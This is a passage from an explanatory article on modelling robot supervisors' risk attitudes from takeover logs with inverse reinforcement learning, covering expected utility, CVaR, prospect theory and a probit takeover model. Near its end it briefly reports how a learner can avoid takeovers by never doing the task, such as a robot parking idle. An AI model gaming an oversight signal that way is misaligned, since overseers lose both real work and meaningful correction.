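# Modelling supervisors' attitudes to risk with inverse reinforcement learning

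## What does a takeover tell a learning robot?

Many robots and automated vehicles are watched by a supervisor, or operator, who can take control of them. A takeover, or intervention, happens when the supervisor replaces the robot's control with their own. For example, a factory worker might steer a robot arm away from a box it is about to crush, or a safety driver might take the wheel of a self-driving test car.

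Engineers train robots on recorded takeovers because a takeover is evidence of what the supervisor wants. They can interpret this evidence with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer the reward or cost function that would explain a person's behaviour.

A supervisor rarely knows that the robot will fail, so they must decide whether to step in based on the chance of failure. How large that chance must be depends partly on their task preferences, meaning how good or bad each outcome is to them when it is certain. It also depends on their risk attitude, meaning how they rank uncertain prospects given those values. Two supervisors can agree exactly on how bad a crash would be and still step in at different moments because one minds gambling more than the other. Most IRL methods ignore this difference and treat the person as risk-neutral, meaning that they judge an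 uncertain prospect only by how good or bad its outcomes are on average. Risk-sensitive IRL instead infers the person's risk attitude or assumes one other than risk neutrality.

### What the log holds

In *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) sort takeovers by who decides when they happen. In a human-gated system, the person watches and decides when to step in. In a robot-gated system, the robot asks for help, for instance when it meets an unfamiliar state. Only human-gated takeovers reveal much about a supervisor's attitude to risk, because a programmed rule sets the timing of robot-gated ones. Wan and colleagues also point out that a human-gated takeover can stop an action before it causes a failure, and gives the robot an example of what to do where it needed help.

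Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) model this setting simply in *Robot Learning on the Job*. At each moment the robot's controller picks an action, and the robot carries it out unless the supervisor has taken over, in which case the supervisor's action replaces it. Each log entry contains the situation, the action, the task reward and a flag that shows whether the action came from a human demonstration, the robot or a takeover.

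Entries without a takeover are also informative when the supervisor could have stepped in, because letting the robot run is a choice. If a consistent supervisor lets the robot run at a 1% risk of a crash but takes over at 3%, their limit lies between those two levels.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a fuller record. It covers the time before the takeover, the takeover itself and the time after the robot resumes, along with the trigger, the outcome, and both the action the robot proposed and the one carried out. Once the supervisor has the controls, the executed action is their own, so only the proposed action shows what they may have been objecting to. The record doesn't include the supervisor's estimate of the probability of failure, so a learner has to get that number from somewhere else or assume it.

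Robots already train on takeover data. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of fleets of up to 96 robots, operators watched the robots and took over when they saw a need for correction. The system stored each successful episode in full and marked whether the operator or the robot was acting in each frame. Takeovers from many robots helped train one shared policy. The engineers left the first moments of each takeover out of training because people often hesitate or jerk the controls at first. The robots then improved further from their own successful runs, without new corrections.

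Keeping only successful episodes is a sensible way to make a robot better at packing phones, but it is less suited to studying risk because it discards the cases in which the supervisor let the robot run and it failed. Those cases would show which dangers the supervisor accepted or failed to notice.

Not every takeover is a response to danger, either. Liu and colleagues give less weight in training to the robot's actions just before a takeover, because they assume the person believed the robot was about to fail. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested a related assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot through three manipulation tasks. Measured against the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they did not. People stepped in because the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. A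 study of eight people and a simulated robot that can't hurt anyone is weak evidence about a car in traffic, but it is enough to show that not every takeover is a sign of fear.

Regulators have met the same ambiguity on public roads. For years California required companies to report each "disengagement" of a self-driving test car, which included cases where the safety driver took control because of a technology failure or some other concern. The last full set of reports covers more than 9 million test miles (California DMV, 2026, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*). Companies and other commenters objected that the rule led to overreporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety, and the department agreed to replace it (California DMV, *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*). Since April 2026 companies have instead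 had to report when a test driver took over in response to a system failure (California State Assembly, 2026, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*).

### Rewards and inverse reinforcement learning

A learner needs a model of the task to infer anything from a log. The usual model is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the current situation, such as the robot's position and speed and the obstacles around it. An *action* is something the robot or person can do in that state. A *reward* is a number that rates how good it is to take that action in that state, and a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The model also gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

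A policy is good if it collects a lot of reward over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected return of a policy $\pi$ that starts from state $s$ in the standard way, which in slightly different notation is

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the possible random outcomes. Taking this average makes the objective risk-neutral. A 10% chance of losing 100 scores the same as a certain loss of 10, so anyone who maximises $V_\pi$ is indifferent between the two.

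Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. IRL, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would make the behaviour sensible. Imitation learning skips the reward and trains the robot to copy what people did. Learning a reward has the advantage that it carries over to situations nobody demonstrated. Rawat and Rust cite work that used 110 million trips from Google Maps data to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and then used the result to recommend routes.

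*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour ill-posed, because several rewards can lead to the same best policy. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If every cost doubles, the best policy stays the same, so a robot that learned the doubled costs would act just as well. The ambiguity is harmful when two explanations fit the log but imply different actions next.

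### A supervisor and a possible crash

Suppose a mobile robot is heading down an aisle. If the supervisor lets it continue, it crashes with probability $p$, causing a loss of $L = 100$; otherwise nothing is lost. A takeover prevents the crash but always causes the supervisor a loss of $c = 10$ in effort and delay. The units are arbitrary.

Letting the robot run leads to an average loss of $100p$. A risk-neutral supervisor therefore takes over when $100p > 10$, that is, when $p$ exceeds 10%. The takeover threshold is the probability of failure above which a supervisor takes over. For a risk-neutral supervisor who judges the danger correctly, it equals $c/L$.

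Real people are not so exact. They get distracted and misjudge distances, and the same person may do different things in two identical situations. IRL usually handles this with *Boltzmann choice*, also known as noisily rational choice, in which people pick better options exponentially more often. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to interpret many kinds of human feedback. If option $i$ has expected reward $R_i$, then

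$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta R_j)}.$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$ they always choose the best (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024).

Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to a person who switches a robot off. The person can either press the switch or do nothing, so pressing it means choosing a robot that stops at that point over one that carries on. A takeover can be modelled the same way. In the aisle, letting the robot run has an expected reward of $-100p$ and taking over has a reward of $-10$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $p = 2\%$, letting it run is better by 8 units, so the supervisor lets it run about 55 times for every takeover ($e^{0.5 \times 8} \approx 55$).

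### Why take over at 2%?

Now suppose the supervisor does take over when the risk of a crash is 2%. A learner can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward by the probability of the person's action under that reward. Say the learner starts with two equally likely candidates for this person's reward from a crash, −100 and −500. If the reward is −100, the probability of a takeover at 2% risk was about 1.8%. If it is −500, letting the robot run has an average reward of −10, the same as taking over, so the probability was 50%. After this one takeover, the learner assigns a probability of about 96.5% to −500.

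The arithmetic is right, but the list of candidates was wrong. Both candidates describe a risk-neutral person who sees the danger correctly, because the Boltzmann formula here uses *expected* reward. They could differ only in how bad a crash would be, so that had to account for all of the person's caution. Jeon and colleagues reason similarly about someone who hits the off switch in a panic. They want the robot to conclude that its next move would have been terrible by that person's standards. That may be so, but the person may have been facing a small chance of something only moderately bad. The problem extends beyond this formula. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms assume that the observed person is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or a maximiser of causal entropy (roughly, someone who seeks reward while keeping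 their actions varied). In their standard forms, all of these score a policy by its average reward.

One takeover at 2% might just be a slip. If the same supervisor keeps doing it, there are at least three explanations:

- The supervisor thinks a crash is five times worse than the learner assumed, 500 and not 100. (A takeover that costs them 2 and not 10 would give the same threshold.)
- They agree that a crash costs 100, but they dislike risk, and would accept a certain loss of 10 to be rid of a 2% chance of losing 100.
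- They agree on the costs and are risk-neutral, but they overestimate the danger. The true probability is 2% and they believe it is 10%.

If the robot only has to predict takeovers in this aisle, it hardly matters which is true. The difference becomes important if conditions change. For example, the supervisor might get a display that shows the true probability of a crash, and trust it. Or a crash might be certain unless the supervisor takes over, but a takeover would now ruin a batch of goods and cost 200.

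| Why they took over at 2% | Display shows a 5% risk; takeover costs 10 | Crash is certain; takeover costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A crash costs them 500 | Takes over | Takes over |
| They dislike risk | Takes over | Lets it crash |
| They overestimated the danger | Lets it run | Lets it crash |

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, warn that a learner can confuse how bad a person considers an outcome with how much they dislike risk. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, together with artificial users who compared pairs of robot actions. Some of these users followed prospect theory, which describes people as weighing losses more heavily than gains and distorting probabilities. A learner that assumed expected utility kept making worse choices for those users than one that also estimated how they treated risk. The simpler learner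 did better for users who maximised expected utility. The experiment involved no human participants or takeovers, so it shows that wrongly assuming expected utility can lead to worse choices, but not how often this would happen with real supervisors.

In the aisle, the robot can do harm by either overestimating or underestimating the cost of a crash. Suppose a crash really costs the supervisor 100 and they take over early only because they dislike risk, but the robot has learned a cost of 500. Faced with a certain crash, it will ruin the batch, at a cost of 200, to avoid a loss of 100. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a crash really costs 500 but the robot attributes the early takeovers to misjudged danger, it will return to a threshold of 10%. At a 9% risk it will then carry on, at an average cost of 45, to spare the supervisor a takeover that costs 10.

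## How can an attitude to risk be written down?

To allow for a supervisor who may dislike risk, a learner needs a formula for that dislike. Economists, psychologists and financial mathematicians have developed four main families of such formulas. Each formula turns an uncertain prospect into a single number, and the supervisor takes over when the number for letting the robot run is worse than the number for stepping in.

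The aisle example from the previous section applies to all four, with $L = 100$, $c = 10$ and a risk-neutral threshold of 10%. Assume for now that the supervisor knows the probability of a crash, $p$, and never makes a slip.

### Expected utility

In expected utility theory, people convert each outcome into a utility and then weight the utilities by their probabilities. For costs, it is simpler to use a disutility $D(z)$, which measures how bad a total cost of $z$ is to the person. They choose the option with the lowest average disutility, $\mathbb{E}[D(Z)]$, where $Z$ is the uncertain cost. If $D$ is a straight line, they are risk-neutral. If $D$ gets steeper as costs rise, each extra unit of cost adds more disutility than the last, so they are risk-averse and prefer the average cost for certain to the gamble. If $D$ gets flatter as costs rise, they are risk-seeking and prefer the gamble.

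A common choice is exponential disutility, $D(z) = e^{\theta z}$, where a larger $\theta$ means a stronger dislike of risk. Letting the robot run then has an average disutility of $p e^{\theta L} + (1-p)$, because a cost of zero has a disutility of 1. Taking over has a disutility of $e^{\theta c}$. Setting the two equal gives the threshold

$$p^* = \frac{e^{\theta c} - 1}{e^{\theta L} - 1}.$$

With $\theta = 0.02$, the numerator is $e^{0.2} - 1 \approx 0.221$ and the denominator is $e^{2} - 1 \approx 6.389$, so the supervisor's threshold for taking over is about 3.5%. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the threshold returns to 10%.

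*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) builds this idea into IRL. A reward function describes the person's task, and a separate utility function, applied to the total reward, describes their attitude to risk. The paper proves that the utility function makes no difference when nothing is random. That is why the risk-averse supervisor in the previous section let the robot crash when the crash was certain and a takeover cost 200.

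Because the utility applies to the total, earlier events can affect later choices. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to be more willing to give up a sure 50 euros for a chance at 150 if they already have 1,000 euros in their wallet. Exponential disutility rules this out, because an earlier cost of $k$ multiplies the disutility of both options by $e^{\theta k}$ and leaves the comparison unchanged. This makes the calculations easy, but it also gives a supervisor who has just watched two robots crash the same threshold as one who has seen no crashes.

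Many economists have also regarded expected utility as a standard of rational choice because of axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) sets out a later version with three conditions. People must be able to rank all lotteries consistently, and their preferences must be continuous, which roughly means that a tiny change in the odds never changes their preferences abruptly. Their preferences must also satisfy *independence*, which means that if they prefer lottery A to lottery B, they must prefer a coin toss between A and any lottery C to a coin toss between B and C, and likewise for any other odds. Anyone who meets all three conditions ranks lotteries by the average value of some utility function.

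### Two problems for expected utility

In *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, Allais (1953) used two choices to challenge expected utility and its plausible-looking independence axiom. The amounts in both choices are in millions of francs.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 100 for certain | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 500, otherwise nothing |

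Allais held that very prudent people pick A in choice 1 and B in choice 2. No utility function $u$ allows this. Picking A in choice 1 means that $u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0)$. Subtracting $0.89\,u(100)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Picking B in choice 2 leads, after subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$, to the same line with the inequality reversed.

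According to Mongin, Allais meant this as an argument about what a rational person may choose, and economists only later treated it as an experimental refutation. The experimental evidence against independence is still strong. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers a similar pair of choices, with payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, and 53% chose the combination that violates independence.

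The finding matters for takeovers because a takeover in the aisle removes the risk of a crash entirely. Under expected utility, cutting that risk from 1% to zero is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 11% to 10%. Allais's prudent people would value the cut to zero more, and expected utility leaves out this extra appeal.

The other problem is about the size of the stakes. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin (2000) considers someone who turns down a 50–50 bet to lose 10 dollars or gain 11, however rich they are. If they maximise expected utility, the next 11 dollars are worth no more to them than the last 10. On average, each dollar they might gain is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as each dollar they might lose. If they were 21 dollars richer they would refuse the bet again, which brings the factor down to $(10/11)^2$, or about 5/6. Repeating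 the step shows that a dollar 880 dollars above their current wealth is worth at most 1/2,000 as much to them as one they already have. Such a person would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose 100 dollars or gain any amount, however large.

Hardly anyone is like that, yet many people turn down the small bet. Rabin concludes that the declining value of each extra dollar doesn't explain caution over modest stakes. If people who are paid a few dollars to supervise a simulated robot turn out to be cautious, their caution needs some other explanation, because expected utility over wealth predicts that they will be almost risk-neutral.

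Rabin's argument does not strictly apply if an engineer applies the disutility to the cost of a single run and leaves out wealth. But a similar problem arises when the costs change scale. If $\theta$ stays at 0.02 and both costs are divided by ten, so that a takeover costs 1 and a crash costs 10, the threshold rises to 9.1%, which is close to risk-neutral. If the original costs are instead multiplied by ten, the supervisor takes over even when the chance of a crash is one in 76 million. A value of $\theta$ that fits a person's behaviour with cardboard boxes will give absurd predictions for forklifts. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) cites Rabin's result as a drawback of exponential disutility and uses risk measures instead.

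### Conditional value at risk

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. The simplest example is the average. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. At $\alpha = 1$ it equals the average over all outcomes, and smaller values of $\alpha$ describe more cautious people.

For costs that vary continuously, Singh and colleagues define it as

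$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[Z \mid Z \ge v_{1-\alpha}(Z)\right],$$

where the *value at risk* $v_{1-\alpha}(Z)$ is the lowest cost that $Z$ stays at or below with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The aisle has only two possible costs, 0 and 100, and there this formula breaks down. If $p = 2\%$ and $\alpha = 10\%$, the value at risk is 0. Every outcome costs at least 0, so the formula returns the plain average of 2. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended CVaR to discrete losses like these. A definition that works for both kinds is

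$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(Z - \eta,\, 0)\right]\right\}.$$

Out of 1,000 runs with a 2% risk of a crash, about 20 end in one. The worst 10% of runs are those 20 crashes and 80 runs in which nothing happened. If each crash has a cost of 100, the average cost of these 100 runs is $20 \times 100 / 100 = 20$. In general, the CVaR of letting the robot run is $pL/\alpha$ when $p \le \alpha$, and $L$ when $p$ is larger.

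A takeover costs 10 in every case, so its CVaR is 10 whatever $\alpha$ is. The supervisor steps in when $pL/\alpha > c$, which gives a threshold of

$$p^* = \frac{\alpha c}{L}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ the threshold is $0.1 \times 10/100 = 1\%$. The supervisor in the previous section who kept taking over at 2% would have $\alpha = 0.2$. Multiplying both costs by ten does not change the threshold, so CVaR avoids the problem with forklifts.

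A drawback of CVaR is that it stops rising once $p$ reaches $\alpha$, because the worst fraction of outcomes then consists entirely of crashes. A supervisor with $\alpha = 0.1$ would treat a 10% and a 50% chance of a crash as equally bad, and wouldn't accept even a small delay to reduce the chance from 50% to 10%.

Engineers also use CVaR to make robots themselves cautious. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) train robots to keep the CVaR of their costs below a limit, because a limit on the average would still permit rare catastrophes. Anyone comparing papers has to check what $\alpha$ stands for. Some authors use it for the worst fraction of outcomes, as here, and others for the remaining fraction, so that 0.9 means the worst 10%. McCarthy and colleagues' formulas mix the two conventions.

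### Coherent risk measures

CVaR belongs to a larger family. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk ought to have, and called measures with all four *coherent*. The theory has since grown up mainly around banks and their regulators, though Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, point to its strong links with the theory of preferences. Singh and colleagues apply it to people whose behaviour a robot observes. For a risk measure $\rho$ and any uncertain costs $Z$ and $Z'$, the four axioms are:

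- *Monotonicity.* If $Z \le Z'$ however things turn out, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$.
- *Translation invariance.* $\rho(Z + a) = \rho(Z) + a$. Adding a certain cost of 5 to every outcome adds 5 to the risk.
- *Positive homogeneity.* $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda \rho(Z)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$. Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- *Subadditivity.* $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. Two risks taken together are no worse than the sum of the two taken separately.

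Subadditivity is the axiom that value at risk fails. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of a crash that causes a loss of 100. At the 95% level, the value at risk of each robot is 0, because its chance of crashing is below 5%. But the chance that at least one of them crashes is $1 - 0.96^2 \approx 7.8\%$, so the value at risk of the pair is 100. Someone using this measure would approve each robot separately but be alarmed by the pair. CVaR satisfies all four axioms.

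Artzner and colleagues also established what all coherent measures have in common. In the form that Singh and colleagues use, for a finite number of outcomes, a risk measure is coherent if and only if there is a closed, convex set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions such that

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_i q(i)\, Z(i).$$

The set $\mathcal{Q}$, called the risk envelope, is convex, which means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it. A person with a coherent risk measure behaves as though they had considered every distribution in the envelope and prepared for the worst one. A larger envelope corresponds to a more cautious person.

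With only two outcomes, each distribution in the envelope is just a probability of a crash, and only the highest one matters. This highest probability, $\bar{q}(p)$, usually depends on the true probability $p$. The supervisor takes over when $\bar{q}(p) \times 100 > 10$, so their threshold is the value of $p$ at which $\bar{q}(p)$ reaches 10%. A risk-neutral supervisor's envelope contains only $p$, so their threshold is 10%. If the envelope contains every distribution, $\bar{q}(p)$ is 1 and the supervisor takes over whenever a crash is possible.

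CVaR lies between these. Its envelope contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most $1/\alpha$ times its true probability. If $p = 2\%$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability of a crash can be anything from 0 to 20%. The worst average cost is therefore $20\% \times 100 = 20$, which matches the result from the 1,000 runs above.

The family also contains measures that, unlike CVaR, distinguish between crash probabilities above $\alpha$. One is an equal mixture of the plain average and CVaR. With $\alpha = 0.1$, letting the robot run scores $0.5 \times 100p + 0.5 \times 1{,}000p = 550p$ for small $p$, so the threshold is $10/550 \approx 1.8\%$. A supervisor with this measure scores a 10% chance of a crash at 55 and a 50% chance at 75, and would accept some delay to reduce the chance from 50% to 10%.

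Coherent measures can reproduce Allais's choices too. Suppose someone scores a prospect as 70% of its average payoff plus 30% of its worst payoff. In choice 1, option B has an average payoff of 139 and a worst payoff of zero, so it scores $0.7 \times 139 = 97.3$ and the person prefers a certain 100. In choice 2, the worst payoff of both options is zero, and the person prefers B because it scores 35 and the other option scores 7.7.

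These measures can't describe a taste for risk. As long as the envelope includes the true distribution, the worst average cost is at least as high as the true one, so the threshold can't exceed $c/L$. The axioms alone would permit an envelope that excludes the true distribution and contains only lower probabilities of a crash, but that would describe someone who underestimates the danger rather than someone who knows the odds and likes the gamble. Singh and colleagues accordingly describe their model as ranging from risk-neutral to worst-case.

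### Known and unknown odds

The assumption that the supervisor knows $p$ is convenient but rarely true. Decision theorists speak of *risk* when people know the odds, as in roulette, and of *ambiguity* when they don't. A supervisor watching a robot approach a stack of pallets can see its speed, the gap and perhaps a hesitant turn, but doesn't know the probability of a crash. Past runs give some guidance, though the floor may be wetter today or the software newer. Singh and colleagues call outcomes in driving inherently ambiguous, and in their model the person knows which disturbances could occur but not how likely each one is.

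The distinction matters if people treat a best guess differently from a known probability. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do. Singh and colleagues retell his argument with two urns. Urn 1 contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn 2 contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people prefer to draw from urn 1 when offered 10 dollars for a red ball, and they still prefer it when offered 10 dollars for a black ball. If they were acting on a best guess, they would have to think that fewer than half the balls in urn 2 are red and that fewer than half are black, which can't both be true.

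No utility function can explain these choices, because they imply inconsistent probabilities whatever value a person places on 10 dollars. Ellsberg concluded that in such situations we cannot infer meaningful probabilities from people's choices, even roughly. The same problem may prevent us from inferring a supervisor's beliefs from a log of takeovers.

A risk envelope can account for the urn example. Suppose someone thinks anywhere from 40% to 60% of the balls in urn 2 could be red. In the worst case, a bet on either colour from urn 2 is worth 4 dollars on average, while either bet on urn 1 is worth 5.

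The same reasoning can lead a supervisor to take over early. A supervisor with a new robot might put the probability of a crash between 0.5% and 12%. A risk-neutral person who settled on the middle of that range, about 6%, would let the robot run. Someone who prepares for the worst would act on 12%, expect an average loss of 12 from letting it run, and take over instead, for a loss of 10.

One envelope covers both dislike of risk and dislike of ambiguity, which Singh and colleagues count as an advantage. It is an advantage for predicting what a person will do under the same conditions, but the two dislikes call for different responses. A trustworthy display of the true odds, like the one in the previous section, would help a supervisor who minded only the ambiguity, but not one who dislikes risk.

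People do not always avoid ambiguity. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people often prefer to bet on an event in their own area of competence than on a matched game of chance, even though the event's odds are vague and the game's are clear. An operator who has worked with the same robot for three years may therefore be more comfortable relying on a hunch than on a stated probability.

### Prospect theory

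Kahneman and Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose, rather than how they ought to. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, often the way things are now. A change matters less the further it is from that point, so going from a loss of 10 to a loss of 20 feels like a bigger change than going from 110 to 120. People also feel losses more strongly than equal gains, which is called *loss aversion*, and they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones.

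In the 1992 version, Tversky and Kahneman fitted these ideas to the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with sure amounts of money over three one-hour sessions. With the median estimates, the value of a gain or loss $x$ is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

The number 2.25 measures loss aversion. When a gamble offered an even chance of losing 100 dollars, the typical student wanted a chance to win about 202 before accepting it. The weight of a probability $p$ of a loss is

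$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}, \qquad \delta = 0.69.$$

For gains the exponent is 0.61. A 10% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 17%.

In the aisle, suppose the reference point is a clean run with no crash and no takeover. Letting the robot continue is worth $-2.25 \times 100^{0.88} \times w(p)$ and taking over is worth $-2.25 \times 10^{0.88}$. The 2.25 cancels because both options involve only losses. At the threshold,

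$$w(p^*) = \left(\frac{10}{100}\right)^{0.88} \approx 0.132.$$

Trying values of $p$ in the weighting formula gives $w(6.6\%) \approx 0.132$, so the threshold is about 6.6%.

If the value function were a straight line, the weighting of probabilities would lower the threshold from 10% to about 4.2%. The curve of the value function alone would raise it to 13.2%, because a loss of 100 feels less than ten times as bad as a loss of 10. The students' raw answers fit the two effects combined. The typical student found a 5% chance of losing 100 dollars about as bad as losing 8 dollars for certain, so paying 10 dollars to avoid it would not quite have been worth it.

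When losses are likely, the same person becomes risk-seeking. If a takeover meant a loss of 50 instead of 10, a risk-neutral supervisor would step in at a 50% chance of a crash, but under prospect theory the threshold is 64%. Tversky and Kahneman give the same figure in dollars, with a sure loss of $100 being as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200. Many people would rather risk a crash than accept the large loss from a takeover, and no coherent measure with the true odds in its envelope can represent this risk-seeking. For gains the pattern reverses, and people gamble on long shots but play safe when they are likely to win. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full fourfold pattern.

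The threshold depends heavily on the reference point. If a supervisor has already decided to take over, they expect the loss of 10, and letting the robot run looks like a gamble between a gain of 10 and a loss of 90. Loss aversion then no longer cancels, and the threshold falls from 6.6% to about 1.7%, even though the robot and the costs are the same. Tversky and Kahneman say there is no formal theory for determining how people frame their options, so a modeller has to guess the reference point or try to infer it.

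There are also reasons to be cautious about applying these numbers to supervisors. The weighting formula fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but the chance that a working robot crashes in the next few seconds is normally far below 5%. Tversky and Kahneman note that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. The formula also applies only to known odds. When the odds are unclear, the theory can attach weights directly to events, but then the modeller needs a weight for each kind of event. Finally, how cautious a student was about likely gains was almost unrelated to how cautious they were about unlikely losses, and Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion. If that holds for supervisors, a risk attitude measured in one situation may be a poor guide to another.

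### How far apart the models are

The differences between kinds of supervisor become clear when the costs in the aisle change. The table shows how likely a crash must be before each kind takes over.

| Model | Takeover costs 10, crash costs 100 | Takeover costs 50, crash costs 100 | Takeover costs 100, crash costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Exponential disutility, $\theta = 0.02$ | 3.5% | 27% | 1 in 76 million |
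| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Coherent: half average, half CVaR | 1.8% | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| Prospect theory, 1992 medians, clean run as reference point | 6.6% | 64% | 6.6% |

The parameters are only examples, so readers can't infer much from the first column about which model is more cautious in general. Exponential disutility with $\theta \approx 0.029$ and CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$ fit a supervisor who takes over at a 2% risk equally well. If the cost of a takeover rose to 50, the supervisor would wait for a 19% risk under the exponential model but only 10% under CVaR. A learner would need to see the person supervise under different costs to choose between the two models.

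## How is the decision to take over modelled?

The thresholds in the previous section assume that the supervisor never slips. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) proposed a formula that gives the probability of a takeover and allows for slips, and they used it to train robots. The supervisor in their model is risk-neutral, but a risk attitude is easy to add.

### Comparing two actions

A supervisor usually has to decide before seeing what the robot will do next. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore include a *mental model*, the person's beliefs about how likely the robot is to take each action. Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. The person steps in because they predict that the robot will break the jar. If the jar were plastic, they might predict the same action and not step in.

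In the model, the person thinks of the action $a$ that they would take themselves in the current state $s$. They compare its value with the average value of the actions they expect from the robot. They take over if their own action is better by more than $c$, the cost of a takeover, give or take a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

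$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a) = \Phi\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat{\pi}}\left[Q(s,a')\right] - c}{\sigma}\right).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the mental model. The function $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. For example, $\Phi(0)$ is 50%, $\Phi(1)$ is about 84% and $\Phi(-1)$ is about 16%. The formula is a probit model. The person might have any of several actions in mind, so the overall probability of a takeover is an average of the formula over those actions.

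In the aisle, the supervisor's own action is to stop the robot. The advantage of stopping is the average loss it prevents, $100p$. With $c = 10$ and $\sigma = 5$, the supervisor takes over about 5% of the time when the risk of a crash is 2%, half the time when it is 10%, and about 95% of the time when it is 18%.

A learner doesn't know $Q$, so Korkmaz and Bıyık rewrite the formula in terms of the person's policy. They assume that the person chooses their own actions by Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$. The difference in value between two actions is then the logarithm of how many times more often the person picks one than the other. If the person picks one action 20 times as often as another, it is better by $\ln 20 \approx 3$ units. These differences are enough because the formula contains no other values. During training, the robot's own policy, a neural network, replaces the person's policy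 in the formula, and nobody has to write down a reward.

### Learning from quiet moments

Earlier methods either ignored the moments without a takeover or weighted them by a rule of thumb. MILE uses the formula to treat them as evidence. In the first section's example, a crash costs this supervisor either 100 or 500, and the learner has to infer which. At a 2% risk, the probit formula with $c = 10$ and $\sigma = 5$ gives a 5% chance of a takeover if a crash costs 100 and a 50% chance if it costs 500. Starting from even odds, one pass at 2% risk without a takeover raises the probability that a crash costs 100 to about 65%. Five such passes raise it to 96%, provided that the supervisor was watching and decided afresh each time.

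The absence of takeovers is a limited guide to what people want. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that is supposed to land, which can avoid takeovers by landing well or by never going near the ground. Similarly, a robot that parks at the end of the aisle will never need a takeover.

Training adjusts two neural networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for the person's mental model. It minimises the average of two losses:

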